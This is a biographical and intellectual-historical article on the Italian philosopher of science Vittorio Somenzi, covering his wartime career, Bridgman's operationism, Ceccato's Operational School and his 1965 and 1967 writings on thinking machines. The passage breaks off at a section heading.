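# Vittorio Somenzi (1918–2003), philosopher of science and interpreter of cybernetics in Italy

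## From physics and the air force to a chair in Rome

Vittorio Somenzi (1918–2003) was an Italian philosopher of science. He trained as a physicist, served in the air force for about twenty-five years and was the first to hold a chair of philosophy of science at the University of Rome, now usually called Sapienza. Italian readers know him mainly for two anthologies, *La filosofia degli automi* ("The Philosophy of Automata", 1965) and *La fisica della mente* ("The Physics of the Mind", 1969), which made the foreign debate on thinking machines available in Italian. He was also an operationist. He followed the American physicist Percy Bridgman, who held that the meaning of a scientific concept lies in the operations scientists use to apply or measure it. Gozzano (2015), writing on Italian philosophy in the journal *Rue Descartes*, names Somenzi as the main representative of that view in Rome.

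Ten years after Somenzi's death, his old university held a two-day conference on his legacy. The programme, *Naturale e Artificiale* (Sapienza Università di Roma, 2013), says that his themes, such as breaking down the barriers between the physical and the mental or between natural and artificial minds, may now look like normal science but did not when he took them up. It credits his intellectual sensibility and explicitly rules out prophecy. This is a tribute by admirers, but the dates support it. His first collection of texts on cybernetics came out in 1953, only five years after the subject got its name.

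Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named it in 1948, after the Greek word for a steersman. Its basic idea is feedback, the return of information about a system's output to its input, so that the system can correct itself. A thermostat, for example, turns the boiler on when the room falls below a chosen temperature and off again once the room has warmed. A servomechanism is a machine that uses feedback to reach or hold a set position, speed or course. An aircraft's automatic pilot is a servomechanism that measures how far the nose has swung from the set heading, moves the rudder against the swing, and eases it back as the error shrinks. If the correction is too strong or too late, the aircraft overshoots and begins to swing from side to side. Wiener had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns during the war,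 and he thought the same mathematics applied to a hand reaching for a glass and to the tremor of a patient whose hand overshoots it. The engineering side of cybernetics was close to the daily work of a physicist in an air force.

### Physics and mathematics, 1918–1941

Carlo Veronesi's *Vittorio Somenzi filosofo della creatività scientifica* (2022), a profile in the newspaper of a Mantuan cultural society, is the fullest short account of Somenzi's life. It draws on earlier biographies and is broadly accurate, but two of its claims about the war years need checking.

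Somenzi was born on 2 April 1918 in Redondesco, a village in the province of Mantua. He went to primary school in Brescia and studied in Perugia from the age of eleven. He attended a technical institute there, then also took the scientific school-leaving diploma, which he needed to enrol in physics at the University of Milan. He graduated in 1940 with a thesis on superconductivity, the complete loss of electrical resistance in some metals at very low temperatures.

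His supervisor was Giovanni Gentile jr., son of the idealist philosopher of the same name. According to Veronesi, the younger Gentile was a friend and collaborator of the physicists Enrico Fermi and Ettore Majorana. *Studenti Fisica SNS 1848 1998*, a list of physicists who studied at the Scuola Normale in Pisa, includes Fermi under 1918 and Gentile under 1923. It gives Gentile's dates as 1906–1942, so he died two years after Somenzi took his degree.

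Superconductivity was then unexplained, and the theory physicists now accept for ordinary superconducting metals came only in 1957. Somenzi continued to work on superconductivity for a while. The MaRDI portal, a database of mathematical research, lists one paper of his from 1940 and another from 1941. The second deals with the electrodynamic interaction of two electrons and with the theory of Heinrich Welker, a German physicist who had tried to explain superconductivity by magnetic forces between electrons. The list is marked as incomplete, so there may be more papers, but these two show that he had begun a career in theoretical physics before the war took him away from it.

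Veronesi dates the degree to 10 May 1940, "the day Italy entered the war", but Italy declared war on France and Britain on 10 June. On 10 May, Germany attacked France and the Low Countries, and Italy was still neutral. Either Somenzi graduated on 10 June and the month is wrong, or he graduated on 10 May and someone later confused the German offensive with the Italian declaration. The first seems more likely, since a student would remember graduating on the day his country went to war, and a biographer could easily get the month wrong. The year is not in doubt, but only the university's register could settle the month.

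A deferral of military service let him continue studying. He moved to Rome and attended a course at the National Institute of Higher Mathematics until June 1941. His call-up papers came in July.

### Wartime service

Somenzi first served in the army engineers. A few months later, at his own request, he transferred to the Regia Aeronautica, the royal air force. In 1942 he became a second lieutenant in its engineering corps, stationed at the observatory on Lake Bracciano, north of Rome. He soon exchanged his reserve commission for a permanent one and joined the air staff as a lieutenant.

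The Italian air force, in which Somenzi had chosen to make his career, split in 1943, after Mussolini fell on 25 July and the new government's armistice with the Allies became public on 8 September. Mussolini's new republic at Salò raised its own air force in the north, while the royal Italian air force in the south joined the British and Americans. Somenzi reached Allied territory and enlisted there in the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American wartime intelligence agency, which was gathering military information and building links with the occupied north.

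Early in 1945, or in the spring, Somenzi parachuted behind German lines into the Alpine foothills near Belluno, where partisan brigades took him in. He then moved north to the mountain district of Cadore to head intelligence for the "P.F. Calvi" partisan brigade. Veronesi writes that in this role Somenzi located and freed more than a hundred prominent prisoners of the Third Reich on 1 May 1945. Veronesi's list of them includes Léon Blum, the former French prime minister; Kurt von Schuschnigg, chancellor of Austria before the German annexation; two English officers who were nephews of Winston Churchill; a nephew of the Soviet foreign minister Molotov; Mario Badoglio, son of the Italian marshal; and General Sante Garibaldi, of the family of the national hero.

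The group certainly existed. In *WWII's Most Unusual Rescue*, Larry Loftis describes the lorries that carried it towards Villabassa, a village in the Puster Valley just north of Cadore. His list also includes Schuschnigg and a former prime minister of Hungary, the commander-in-chief of the Greek army with four of his generals, and German officers who had lost Hitler's favour, including Franz Halder, the former chief of the general staff. Loftis also names Captain Peter Churchill of the British sabotage service SOE. Neither he nor Jack Churchill, another officer in the group, was related to the prime minister, but the Gestapo believed that Peter was, which probably helped to keep him alive. Veronesi's "nephews" therefore seem to be a wartime story that nobody corrected.

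Somenzi is harder to fit into historians' usual account of the release. SS guards had brought about 140 prisoners over the Alps from Dachau, and the prisoners had reason to fear that the guards had orders to kill them. One of the German officers among the prisoners, Colonel Bogislaw von Bonin, telephoned the German army command in Italy and asked for protection. On 30 April Captain Wichard von Alvensleben of the regular army surrounded the SS detachment with his men and made it withdraw. The prisoners moved to a hotel on Lake Braies, still under German army guard, and American troops reached them there on 4 May.

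On that timetable, the SS had lost control of the prisoners by 1 May and the Americans had not yet arrived. But partisans were active in the area, and General Garibaldi, one of the prisoners, was in touch with them. As a brigade's intelligence officer with American contacts, Somenzi could well have found out who was being held near Villabassa, gone there and sent word to the Allies. Veronesi's first verb, "locate", is therefore believable, but with his second he gives Somenzi sole credit for something in which Alvensleben and the American army played the larger part. By Veronesi's account, the American colonel who headed the OSS gave Somenzi a certificate of appreciation for what he had done, and he rose to captain.

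### The air staff, Harvard and the university

In December 1945 Somenzi returned to the staff of the Italian air force, where he worked on aeronautical technology and, as it reached Italy, on cybernetics. In 1951 he won a fellowship as an experimental physicist and left for Harvard. Bridgman taught there, as did Philipp Frank, a physicist and philosopher who had been Einstein's friend and biographer. Veronesi writes that at Harvard Somenzi also met Fermi and the young Henry Kissinger, who was then editing a journal. Kissinger was a graduate student there, but Fermi was a professor in Chicago, so either he or Somenzi must have travelled for them to meet.

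An Italian translation of Bridgman's *The Logic of Modern Physics* soon followed in 1952, and the air force's research office issued a volume on cybernetics and servomechanisms in 1953. Somenzi also wrote for *Scientia*, an Italian journal that covered all the sciences and their philosophy. Somenzi (1954) is a one-page review of a German book by Carl Ramsauer on the history of the basic experiments of physics. He later reviewed the collection *Cybernetics of the Nervous System* (Somenzi, 1968) and *General System Theory* by the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy (Somenzi, 1971) for the journal. These short reviews show that he kept up with physics, brain research and biology, first as an officer and later as a professor.

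In 1955 he obtained the *libera docenza* in philosophy of science, which qualified him to teach the subject at university but did not give him a post. In 1956 Rome appointed him to teach it as an *incarico*, meaning that he gave the course without holding a chair, and he obtained the chair later.

Philosophy of science had hardly any place in Italian universities before then. The idealism of Benedetto Croce and the elder Gentile had dominated philosophy for decades, and Croce held that the concepts of natural science had practical uses but gave no real knowledge. Ludovico Geymonat, who studied both philosophy and mathematics at Turin in the late 1920s, later recalled that the students of the two subjects shared a building but did not speak to one another, as Pasini (2008) reports in *Ludovico Geymonat (1908-1991)*. Geymonat became the first professor of philosophy of science in Italy, at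 Milan in 1956, and kept the chair until 1979. Giorello (2013), in *Epistemologia e filosofia della scienza*, dates the start of the subject as a recognised academic discipline in Italy from that appointment. So when Veronesi calls Somenzi holder of "the first chair", he must mean the first at Rome.

Somenzi and Geymonat shared a subject, and both had a scientific degree and had worked with the partisans, Geymonat as political commissar of a communist brigade in Piedmont. They took very different routes to a chair. Geymonat also had a philosophy degree. By Pasini's account, he won a chair of theoretical philosophy at Cagliari in 1947 and taught the history of philosophy at Pavia before he moved to Milan. Somenzi had no philosophy degree and came to the university from a military office. He had by then produced a translation, a technical anthology and some work in physics.

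The year Somenzi received his own chair is uncertain. Veronesi places it after the 1956 appointment but gives no date. He writes that Somenzi combined military and university work for some years and completed his move to full-time professor when he left the air force in 1966. That would fit a chair in the mid-1960s, at about the time of the first anthology, but this is an inference, since Somenzi could have resigned his commission a year or two before or after the appointment.

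### Radio lectures and Leonardo's machines

Somenzi also taught people outside the university. He lectured on the history of science, from Pythagoras and Archimedes to Darwin and Einstein, for *Classe Unica*, a series of educational talks on Italian radio. The lectures became a book, *La scienza nel suo sviluppo storico* ("Science in Its Historical Development"). Their range was wide for someone trained in the physics of metals, and the inclusion of Darwin anticipated his later teaching, in which evolution became one of the main subjects.

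His other venture into history used his knowledge of aircraft. Veronesi reports that he helped to reconstruct some of Leonardo da Vinci's flying machines, which are now in the museum of science and technology in Milan. Leonardo's drawings and notes are often incomplete, so a builder has to decide how the parts join and what they can bear. The Italian state's catalogue of cultural property, the Catalogo generale dei Beni Culturali, gives some independent support for Somenzi's part in the work. It credits two objects jointly to him and Alberto Mario Soldatini: a wing structure from the middle of the twentieth century and a printing press from the second half. The entry mentions neither Leonardo nor the museum, but a wing of that date by an air force engineer is very hard to explain otherwise, and Leonardo also drew a printing press.

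### Last years

Somenzi did not advertise his military past. When he lectured in Mantua in April 1979, he waited until the end to tell the audience that he was born in nearby Redondesco. The local paper had not mentioned it that morning, and Veronesi, who was in the hall, supposes that nobody there knew about the parachute jump either. Colleagues and former students remembered him as a sober, elegant man who spoke briefly at conferences and stayed out of academic quarrels.

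He retired in 1988, at seventy, and remained professor emeritus. He died at his home in Rome on 1 December 2003. In 2011 a Mantuan bank foundation published a large memorial volume, *Vittorio Somenzi. Antologia e testimonianze*, with a biography by Renzo Dall'Ara, a selection of Somenzi's essays and recollections by people who had worked with him. *Roberto Cordeschi. Biographical note and list of publications* lists an essay from the volume, by Gilberto Corbellini and Cordeschi, on why his thought was still current. His books went to the library of Tor Vergata, Rome's second university, and his papers are in the archives of the physics department at Sapienza.

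## Operationism, Silvio Ceccato and the arrival of cybernetics in Italy

Somenzi came to cybernetics both as a physicist interested in Bridgman's question of how scientific concepts get their meaning and as an air force engineer studying machines that correct their own errors. Each interest led to a book, one in 1952 and the other in 1953. He also belonged to the circle of Silvio Ceccato, a Milanese thinker who wanted to do for thought in general what Bridgman had done for physics.

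### Bridgman's operationism

Percy Bridgman (1882–1961) won the Nobel Prize in 1946 for his work on very high pressures. He reached pressures nearly a hundred times higher than anyone before him. All the existing gauges broke down at these pressures, so he had to invent new ones and ask himself what they were measuring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) traces his philosophy partly to this problem and partly to Einstein's special theory of relativity. Einstein had seen that physicists could tell whether two events at the same place were simultaneous, but that they had never fixed a procedure for events far apart. He supplied one, in which two events count as simultaneous if light from each reaches the point midway between them at the same moment. Bridgman concluded that physicists had been using the word "simultaneous" without a settled meaning, and he looked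 for other terms with the same defect.

Bridgman's main example in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) is length. A carpenter measures a plank by laying a ruler along it, while an astronomer can measure the distance to the Moon by sending a light signal there and timing its return. If the round trip takes *t* seconds and light travels at speed *c*, the distance is *ct*/2. For the Moon, *t* is about 2.56 seconds, which gives roughly 384,000 kilometres. Bridgman held that a concept was nothing more than the operations that fix it. Strictly, "ruler length" and "light length" are therefore two concepts and ought to have two names, because they are measured by different operations. A signal to a distant star would take many years to return, so astronomers need longer chains of reasoning. No operation can measure length inside an electron, and Bridgman thought that talk of lengths there had no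 physical meaning.

The standard objection is that this multiplies concepts without end. Mercury, gas and electrical thermometers would each define a different concept of temperature, and every new instrument would add another. The philosopher Carl Hempel argued in 1966 that the result would be unmanageable in practice and endless in theory. In his view, science aims at a few concepts connected by many laws, and scientists often change how they measure something when they learn a better law about it.

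Bridgman had partly answered this in the 1927 book. He required any new operation to give the same numbers as the old one, within experimental error, wherever a physicist can carry out both. If surveyors measure a stretch of ground with a tape and with a light signal and the results agree, they may go on calling both "length". But Bridgman regarded the agreement as only a "practical justification for retaining the same name". His reply therefore limits the number of names but not the number of concepts. On that point Hempel has the better case. A physicist who corrects a faulty thermometer assumes that its reading differs from the actual temperature, which would be impossible if the thermometer defined the concept of temperature.

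It was also unclear what counted as an operation. Bridgman allowed mental ones, such as counting, and "paper-and-pencil" ones, such as calculating. The physicist Henry Margenau replied that the doctrine was trivial if it included these and too narrow if it admitted only laboratory procedures. The dispute has lasted longest in psychology, where experimenters still define a mental trait by the test they use for it. Dellantonio and Pastore (2026), in *Un costruzionismo sperimentale*, argue that this habit helps to fragment psychological theory, a complaint close to Hempel's.

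Somenzi met Bridgman at Harvard in 1951, and the following year the Turin publisher Einaudi brought out his translation of Bridgman's twenty-five-year-old book as *La logica della fisica moderna*. It gave Italian readers operationism in its boldest form at about the time Bridgman was disowning the label. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records, Bridgman had already admitted in 1938 that equating meaning with operations went too far when taken out of context. At a symposium in 1953 he complained that he had created a Frankenstein, and that he abhorred the word "operationism".

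Somenzi could have translated the work without agreeing with its author. Gozzano's description of Somenzi as the main operationist in Rome is better evidence of his views, but it doesn't show whether he accepted the strict rule that each new operation makes a new concept.

### The air force volume of 1953

In 1953 the air force's research office, the Ufficio Studi, published *Principi della cibernetica e dei servomeccanismi* ("Principles of Cybernetics and Servomechanisms"). Veronesi calls it the first collection of texts on the new machines but does not name the contributors. The title pairs cybernetics, Wiener's general science, with servomechanisms, the branch of engineering that an air force needed most. Since the air force published the book, its intended readers seem to have been officers and technicians, and probably few philosophers came across it.

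Other Italians could read Wiener himself in translation. Nebbia (2000), in *Silvio Ceccato (1914-1997)*, recommends Wiener's *Introduzione alla cibernetica*, listing it as a 1953 Boringhieri book. The first edition did appear that year, but from Einaudi, since Boringhieri became a separate firm only in 1957, when it took over Einaudi's scientific list. Despite its title, the book is a translation of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, which Wiener wrote for the general public about the effects of automatic machines on work and society. His more mathematical *Cybernetics* of 1948 also came out in Italian in 1953, from Bompiani. The air force volume was therefore one of three books on the subject that year. Unlike the other two, it gathered several texts for people who worked with such machines. Somenzi edited anthologies again in the 1960s.

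An operationist had good reason to like feedback, because it made talk of purpose testable. To find out whether an automatic pilot "aims" at its heading, for example, one can push the aircraft's nose to the left, then to the right, and see whether it comes back each time. By Bridgman's standard, this test gives the word "aim" a meaning without attributing desires to the machine. This is a reconstruction of how Somenzi's two interests fit together, and he is not known to have made this argument in 1953.

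His background in physics was also typical of Italian cybernetics. According to Termini (2023), in *All'ombra di nuove scienze in fiore*, physicists promoted and funded research on computing and control in Italy, whereas in most countries engineers and mathematicians built it up. The physics committee of the National Research Council (CNR) spent 6.1 per cent of its budget on cybernetics in 1966, although the subject lay outside its duties, and supported groups mainly in Naples, Genoa and Pisa. Eduardo Caianiello, the leading figure in Naples, was a theoretical physicist who regarded the brain as part of nature, to be studied with the methods of physics. In 1961 he published equations for the behaviour of networks of nerve cells. Somenzi had come to cybernetics at least eight years earlier, as an editor of other people's texts.

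### Ceccato and the Italian Operational School

Silvio Ceccato (1914–1997) came from a family of pump and compressor manufacturers near Vicenza. He had a diploma in musical composition and, later, a *libera docenza* in theoretical philosophy. Nebbia credits him with bringing cybernetics to the Italian public through newspaper columns, television and popular books. This is consistent with Somenzi's early start, since the two men had different audiences. In 1949 Ceccato founded the journal *Methodos*, which became the organ of the group later called the Italian Operational School. *The Theoretical Environment around 1965* (Beltrame 2007) dates Ernst von Glasersfeld's participation in the group from 1947, so it was already active two years before the journal was founded. Von Glasersfeld later became known for radical constructivism, the view that people build their knowledge out of their own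 experience rather than copying it from a ready-made world.

Ceccato complained that philosophers treated the contents of thought as objects. He held that a person has to make a triangle, by a series of acts so quick and familiar that they go unnoticed. In the traditional view, the triangle already exists outside the mind, which receives a copy of it. Bridgman had asked what a physicist does to find a length. Ceccato extended this idea to all concepts, including those for which there is nothing to measure, by asking what anyone does to think "thing", "triangle" or "disorder".

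Ceccato's method resembled chemistry in that a limited number of elementary activities would make up every thought, as a small number of elements make up a vast number of compounds. Beltrame, in *La connessione nel mentale*, finds this strategy already in a book Ceccato published in 1951. In *Sul modello per l'attività mentale proposto dalla Scuola Operativa Italiana*, a fuller account of the theory, Beltrame writes that it rested on two decisions, to treat the mental as an activity and to describe that activity as a sequence of elementary acts. Each act was separate from the others, nothing could interrupt it once it had begun, and its duration did not matter.

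The painter Pino Parini, who met Ceccato in 1958 and then worked with his Cybernetics Centre at the University of Milan, describes how this applied to seeing a right-angled triangle. Attention turns to the working of the eye and picks out an unevenness in the scene. The viewer makes this distinct from a background, applying the category "thing", with which every perception starts. The gaze then moves and stops, and the viewer constructs the angles and sides from the points where it stops. Parini and his friends followed this process with the triangle in nine positions. He also drew a set of small circles that looked orderly or disorderly depending on the path the eye took through them.

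For Ceccato, the order of the acts mattered as much as the acts themselves. In his notation, *U* is a unit, such as one shape in a picture, and *R* is a relation between units. In his theory, everyday looking follows the sequence *U–R–U*, in which the viewer sees one shape, relates it to the next and moves on. Looking at something as art uses the same elements in the sequence *U–U–R*, in which the viewer keeps both shapes present and relates them at the end, as parts of one rhythm.

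Much of the evidence for this came from introspection, which Ceccato's group tried to support with studies of eye movements. The Academy of Sciences in Moscow sent them Alfred Yarbus's recordings of the eye movements of people looking at a painting by Ilya Repin. The viewers concentrated on what interested them and ignored the rest, which Parini took as confirmation of Ceccato's account. The recordings do confirm that seeing is active and selective, but they cannot show which mental acts accompany the looking, or that these acts come in separate units.

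### Translation and the machines

The theory had a practical use in machine translation, which had plentiful American funding in the 1950s because of the demand for Russian texts in English. Ceccato also wrote, in his essay *Cybernetics as a Discipline and an Interdiscipline*, that fewer and fewer people could summarise and translate the world's new books and magazines, and that the cybernetician would try to invent a machine to do it. A program that only looks up words cannot tell whether the Italian *spirito* means a soul or alcohol. *Suggestions for Mechanical Translation* (Ceccato and Maretti, 1956) argued that the work had stalled because nobody had a usable description of what people do when they translate. In *Automatic Translation of Languages*, Ceccato (1962) sharply distinguished projects that tried to reproduce the human process from those that did not, and he expected the two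 to remain separate for years. He planned to recover the relations between the words of a sentence, which he took to be the structure of the thought, and then express that thought in the other language. According to Nebbia, the approach briefly attracted great attention, and then the American money stopped.

Ceccato also wanted to show mental operations at work in a machine. His first attempt was Adamo II ("Adam II"), usually dated to 1956. Nebbia describes it as a fragment of Adam's brain and says that Ceccato showed it at Milan's first automation exhibition in April 1957. The machine has since disappeared.

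Its successor, the "machine that observes and describes", was to recognise seven objects: a pear, an apple, a melon, a glass, a plate, a head of lettuce and a mechanical tortoise. Parini's job was to draw the essential structure of each one so that the engineers could store it in the machine. A word such as "pear" would then call up the stored sequence and guide the search by the machine's optical part. The European atomic energy agency Euratom paid for Parini's work from 1961 to 1963, and the CNR supported it afterwards. The group built an optical part, but Parini writes of what the finished machine would have done.

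The most telling criticism of the model came from inside the school, from Beltrame, an engineer who had worked on it. He compared the elementary acts to the notes of a piano. After one note the piano stays silent until someone plays another, and likewise nothing in an elementary act leads to the next. Ceccato held that memory drives thought forward as well as retaining the past. Beltrame objected that this assigns memory a function without explaining how memory performs it. If the driving force were itself a chain of separate acts, it would need a further driver, and so on without end. The model also had no room for learning, because learning changes which act follows which. Beltrame concluded that the body's physical processes could supply the missing dynamics, but he saw that the elementary acts might then become a mere notation for what the brain had already done.

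### Somenzi and Ceccato

Historians of the school usually count Somenzi among its founders, together with Ceccato and the philosopher Giuseppe Vaccarino, but his share in its work is hard to determine. Veronesi's profile of Somenzi does not mention Ceccato or *Methodos*, and Nebbia's profile of Ceccato does not mention Somenzi. *Il mentale in una mente che cambia* (Beltrame, 2020) dates the development of Ceccato's approach to the second half of the 1950s and its stable form to the early 1960s. By then Somenzi was teaching in Rome, while the laboratory was in Milan. His collaboration therefore probably belongs mostly to the early years of *Methodos*, when the group was criticising philosophy and had not yet begun to build machines. It would be unsafe to credit him with any part of the list of mental operations or with Adamo II.

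Somenzi and Ceccato both started from Bridgman's operationism and shared an interest in machines, but they studied the mind differently. Ceccato treated the analysis of mental operations as a discipline of its own. Beltrame explains that mental activity, as Ceccato defined it, has a dimension in time but none in space, so the brain becomes relevant only when someone afterwards relates the activity to a physical organ. A theorist could therefore work out the operations behind "triangle" without knowing any anatomy. Somenzi kept returning to the brain. He reviewed work on the cybernetics of the nervous system, titled his second anthology "The Physics of the Mind", and came to treat evolution as part of the explanation of how people think.

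No known text records a quarrel between Somenzi and Ceccato over this, and a public one is unlikely because Somenzi habitually avoided academic disputes. The documented criticism of Ceccato comes from other members of the school. Beltrame criticized him, and Felice Accame's *Ernst von Glasersfeld and the Italian Operative School* holds that von Glasersfeld's work overcame flaws in Ceccato's approach, especially in language and automatic translation. Beltrame turned to the body because of a fault in Ceccato's model. This brought him closer to the kind of explanation Somenzi preferred, but there is no sign that he took it from Somenzi.

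## Whether machines can think: the anthologies of 1965 and 1969

Twelve years after the air force volume, Somenzi edited *La filosofia degli automi* (1965), a collection on thinking machines with texts by von Neumann, Ryle and others. The 295-page book opens with his introduction and was the third title in a popular science series from the Turin publisher Paolo Boringhieri. An automaton, in this context, is a device, built or only described mathematically, that moves from one state to the next by fixed rules.

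### The contents of *La filosofia degli automi*

The first chapter, "Le basi fisiche del pensiero", seems to come from *The Physical Basis of Mind*, a series of BBC talks published as a book in 1950. Charles Sherrington, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on nerve cells, introduced the series. He observed that physiologists were still asking Aristotle's question of how the mind is attached to the body.

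Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, thought the question was mistaken. In his talk, peasants are frightened by their first train, and their pastor explains how a steam engine works. They follow the explanation, then ask whether there is really a horse inside. Ryle thought that philosophers who look for a mind behind a person's intelligent behaviour make the same mistake. His main book had appeared in Italian in 1955 as *Lo spirito come comportamento* ("Mind as Behaviour").

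"Calcolatori e automi" is a 1953 survey by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. He described machines that did logic, played games or learned, including his own mechanical mouse, which explored a maze by trial and error and then ran it without mistakes. Turing's paper on machine intelligence is followed by "Il calcolatore e il cervello", which has the same title as von Neumann's last, unfinished book, and a chapter on the logic of automata and how they might reproduce. In the book, von Neumann compared the parts of a computer with nerve cells, which are much slower but much smaller and work in large numbers at once. Wiener's "Scienza e società" ("Science and Society") is next, followed by three appendices: "Il libro delle macchine" ("The Book of the Machines"), a piece on the Victorian computer designer Charles Babbage, and "Tre giuochi" ("Three Games").

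Turing's paper appears in Somenzi's 1965 anthology as "Macchine calcolatrici e intelligenza", a literal translation of the English title. A book on artificial intelligence published by Einaudi in 2024 notes that the usual French title is slightly anachronistic because it uses the word for modern computers. For an Italian text, the book cites *Intelligenza meccanica*, a translation published in 1994, twenty-nine years after Somenzi's anthology.

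### Turing's imitation game

Turing began his 1950 paper with the question "Can machines think?" If the answer depended on how people ordinarily use "machine" and "think", he wrote, one might as well hold an opinion poll, so he replaced the question with one about a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who exchanges typed messages with both and has to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before. In most later discussions, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a human being.

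Typed answers hide the players' voices and appearance, and the machine may bluff. In one of Turing's examples, the player is asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, waits about thirty seconds and gives 105,621, which is a hundred too low. A machine that answered instantly and correctly would give itself away. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes.

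The mathematician Aldo de Luca, who taught cybernetics in Naples, calls the test "purely operational". He explains in *Some Reflections on Cybernetics and Its Scientific Heritage* (2006) that it avoids the need for a precise definition of intelligence, which nobody can give. Bridgman had treated the word "simultaneous" in much the same way.

One of the nine objections Turing answered came from Geoffrey Jefferson, a Manchester brain surgeon. Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. Turing replied that, by this standard, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine. Nobody could be sure that other people think either, yet people normally accept that they do because of what they say and do. He then imagined an examiner questioning a machine about a sonnet that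 begins with Shakespeare's comparison to a summer's day. Asked whether "a spring day" would do as well, the machine answers that it would not scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could consistently answer like this.

The reply works against anyone who demands certainty. It is weaker against a critic who says that having the same kind of body and brain gives people a further reason to credit one another with feelings. Turing granted that there was something mysterious about consciousness, but did not think anyone had to solve the mystery before answering his question. He and Jefferson argued about it again in 1952, in a discussion with Max Newman and Richard Braithwaite that *Menti e macchine* (Hosni 2014) includes as an appendix.

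### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

Von Neumann asked whether a machine could build another as complicated as itself. Factory experience suggested that it could not, since a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it cuts. If that held generally, every generation of machines would be simpler than the one before. Living things plainly escape this rule, and in a lecture of 1948 von Neumann showed how a machine could escape it too. He imagined a supply of elementary parts from which the machine could pick what it needed. Writing φ(*X*) for a coded description of a machine *X*, on something like a punched tape, he divided the work among three devices:

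1. The constructor, *A*, reads φ(*X*), collects the parts and builds *X*.
2. The copier, *B*, makes a second φ(*X*) without interpreting it.
3. The controller, *C*, has *A* build *X* and *B* copy the tape, then puts the copy into *X* and releases the result.

*D* is the three devices together, *A* + *B* + *C*. When *D* receives a tape describing another machine, it builds that machine. When it receives its own description, φ(*D*), *A* builds a new *D*, *B* copies φ(*D*), and *C* puts the copy into the new *D*. The original *D* + φ(*D*) has made another *D* + φ(*D*), which can do the same.

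Von Neumann avoided an infinite regress by leaving the tape out of the machine's description. Otherwise, a machine that carries a complete plan of itself would seem to need a plan that includes the plan, and so on. The description φ(*D*) covers only the three devices, and the new machine gets its tape from the copier, *B*. *A* carries out the tape's instructions, while *B* duplicates the tape as an object. De Luca describes a similar double role in the theory of computation, where a whole number can be both a member of a set and the code for one.

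The scheme also allows for inherited change. If the tape describes *D* together with another device *F*, each new machine gets an *F* as well. A copying error in the part about *F* produces an altered *F*, which later generations inherit. An error in the part about *D* usually leaves the offspring unable to reproduce. Biologists worked out the structure of DNA in 1953, five years after the lecture, and later found that cells also use it in both ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide.

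Von Neumann's argument proves that a machine could reproduce itself without contradiction, assuming a ready supply of parts. It does not show whether such a machine would think.

### Butler's and Wiener's warnings

The seller's description of the anthology lists no author for "Il libro delle macchine", but three chapters of Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872) share that title, so the piece is almost certainly his. In the novel, a scholar in an imaginary country argues that consciousness once arose on a planet that had none, so nobody can rule out that it will arise in machines, which are developing far faster than animals ever did. He answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce by noting that red clover cannot either without the bumblebee that carries its pollen, and that people do the same for machines. Another writer replies that machines are only extra limbs of the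 human body. The country's people side with the scholar and destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years. Butler was writing satire, so it is hard to tell how seriously he meant the warning.

Wiener took the dangers of automation seriously. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, available in Italian since 1953, he warned that automatic factories would put people out of work and that leaving decisions to machines was dangerous. In a 1960 article in *Science*, he added that a machine that learns may work too fast for its users to stop it in time, so they must be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they want. He liked to cite W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for two hundred pounds and receive it as compensation for their son's death. "Science and Society" dates from 1961, when Wiener was much occupied with these questions.

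Somenzi printed these texts, which shows he thought them worth reading, but he is not known to have given any warning himself. His recorded statements from the next two years are hopeful.

### Somenzi's own view: the Pisa congress of 1967

In 1965 the Italian Philosophical Society chose Augusto Guzzo, a Catholic philosopher from Turin, as its president. Guido Calogero became one of the two vice-presidents, and Somenzi became secretary. The new council picked "Man and the Machine" as the theme of the next national congress and asked Somenzi for the main paper, which he wrote in the summer of 1966. In his chronicle in *Athenet*, the magazine of the University of Pisa, Claudio Pogliano dates both Somenzi's departure from the air force and his chair in Rome to 1966, which settles the date that Veronesi left open.

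In "Uomini e macchine" ("Men and Machines"), Somenzi told philosophers that they could no longer discuss machines as if the word meant only clocks, locomotives and looms. It now also covered ideal automata such as Turing's universal calculators, and he saw no insurmountable obstacle in principle to building them. Scientists used these automata as mathematical models to explain mental activity, and engineers used them as plans for ever more efficient artificial substitutes for the brain.

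Somenzi admitted that early forecasts had perhaps been too optimistic. Ten or fifteen years earlier, people had expected machines to discover theorems and laws of nature, win chess championships, translate and hold conversations, but the results so far were modest. He still expected the gap between machine work and human mental work to narrow. He wrote that a philosopher from outside the field would not be greatly surprised if computers showed truly autonomous intellectual abilities. Pogliano suspects that this was partly wishful thinking and partly flattery of the audience.

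At the congress in April 1967, Somenzi argued that the concept of information separated the new machines from the old. He said that a calculating machine provides exactly the same information as a person doing the same calculation, although the two are made of very different material. This is close to functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of the role it plays, not what it is made of. But Somenzi's remark is about the result of a calculation, and someone could accept it and still deny that the machine understands the result, as most of his critics did.

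Many in the hall suspected Somenzi of materialism. In his closing speech he preferred to call the approach "a kind of formalism", since it dealt with the form of material structures and left open what matter ultimately is. He also regretted that nobody had shown the participants a program that imitated learning or induction. The complaint suits an operationist, who would want to see what a machine does before arguing about what to call it. Without demonstrations, he said, the congress had risked becoming a dry exchange of professions of faith, for or against, by philosophers and scientists relying on second-hand information. He wondered whether a proper cybernetics congress, followed by a philosophical discussion, would have been better.

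### Calogero and the critics

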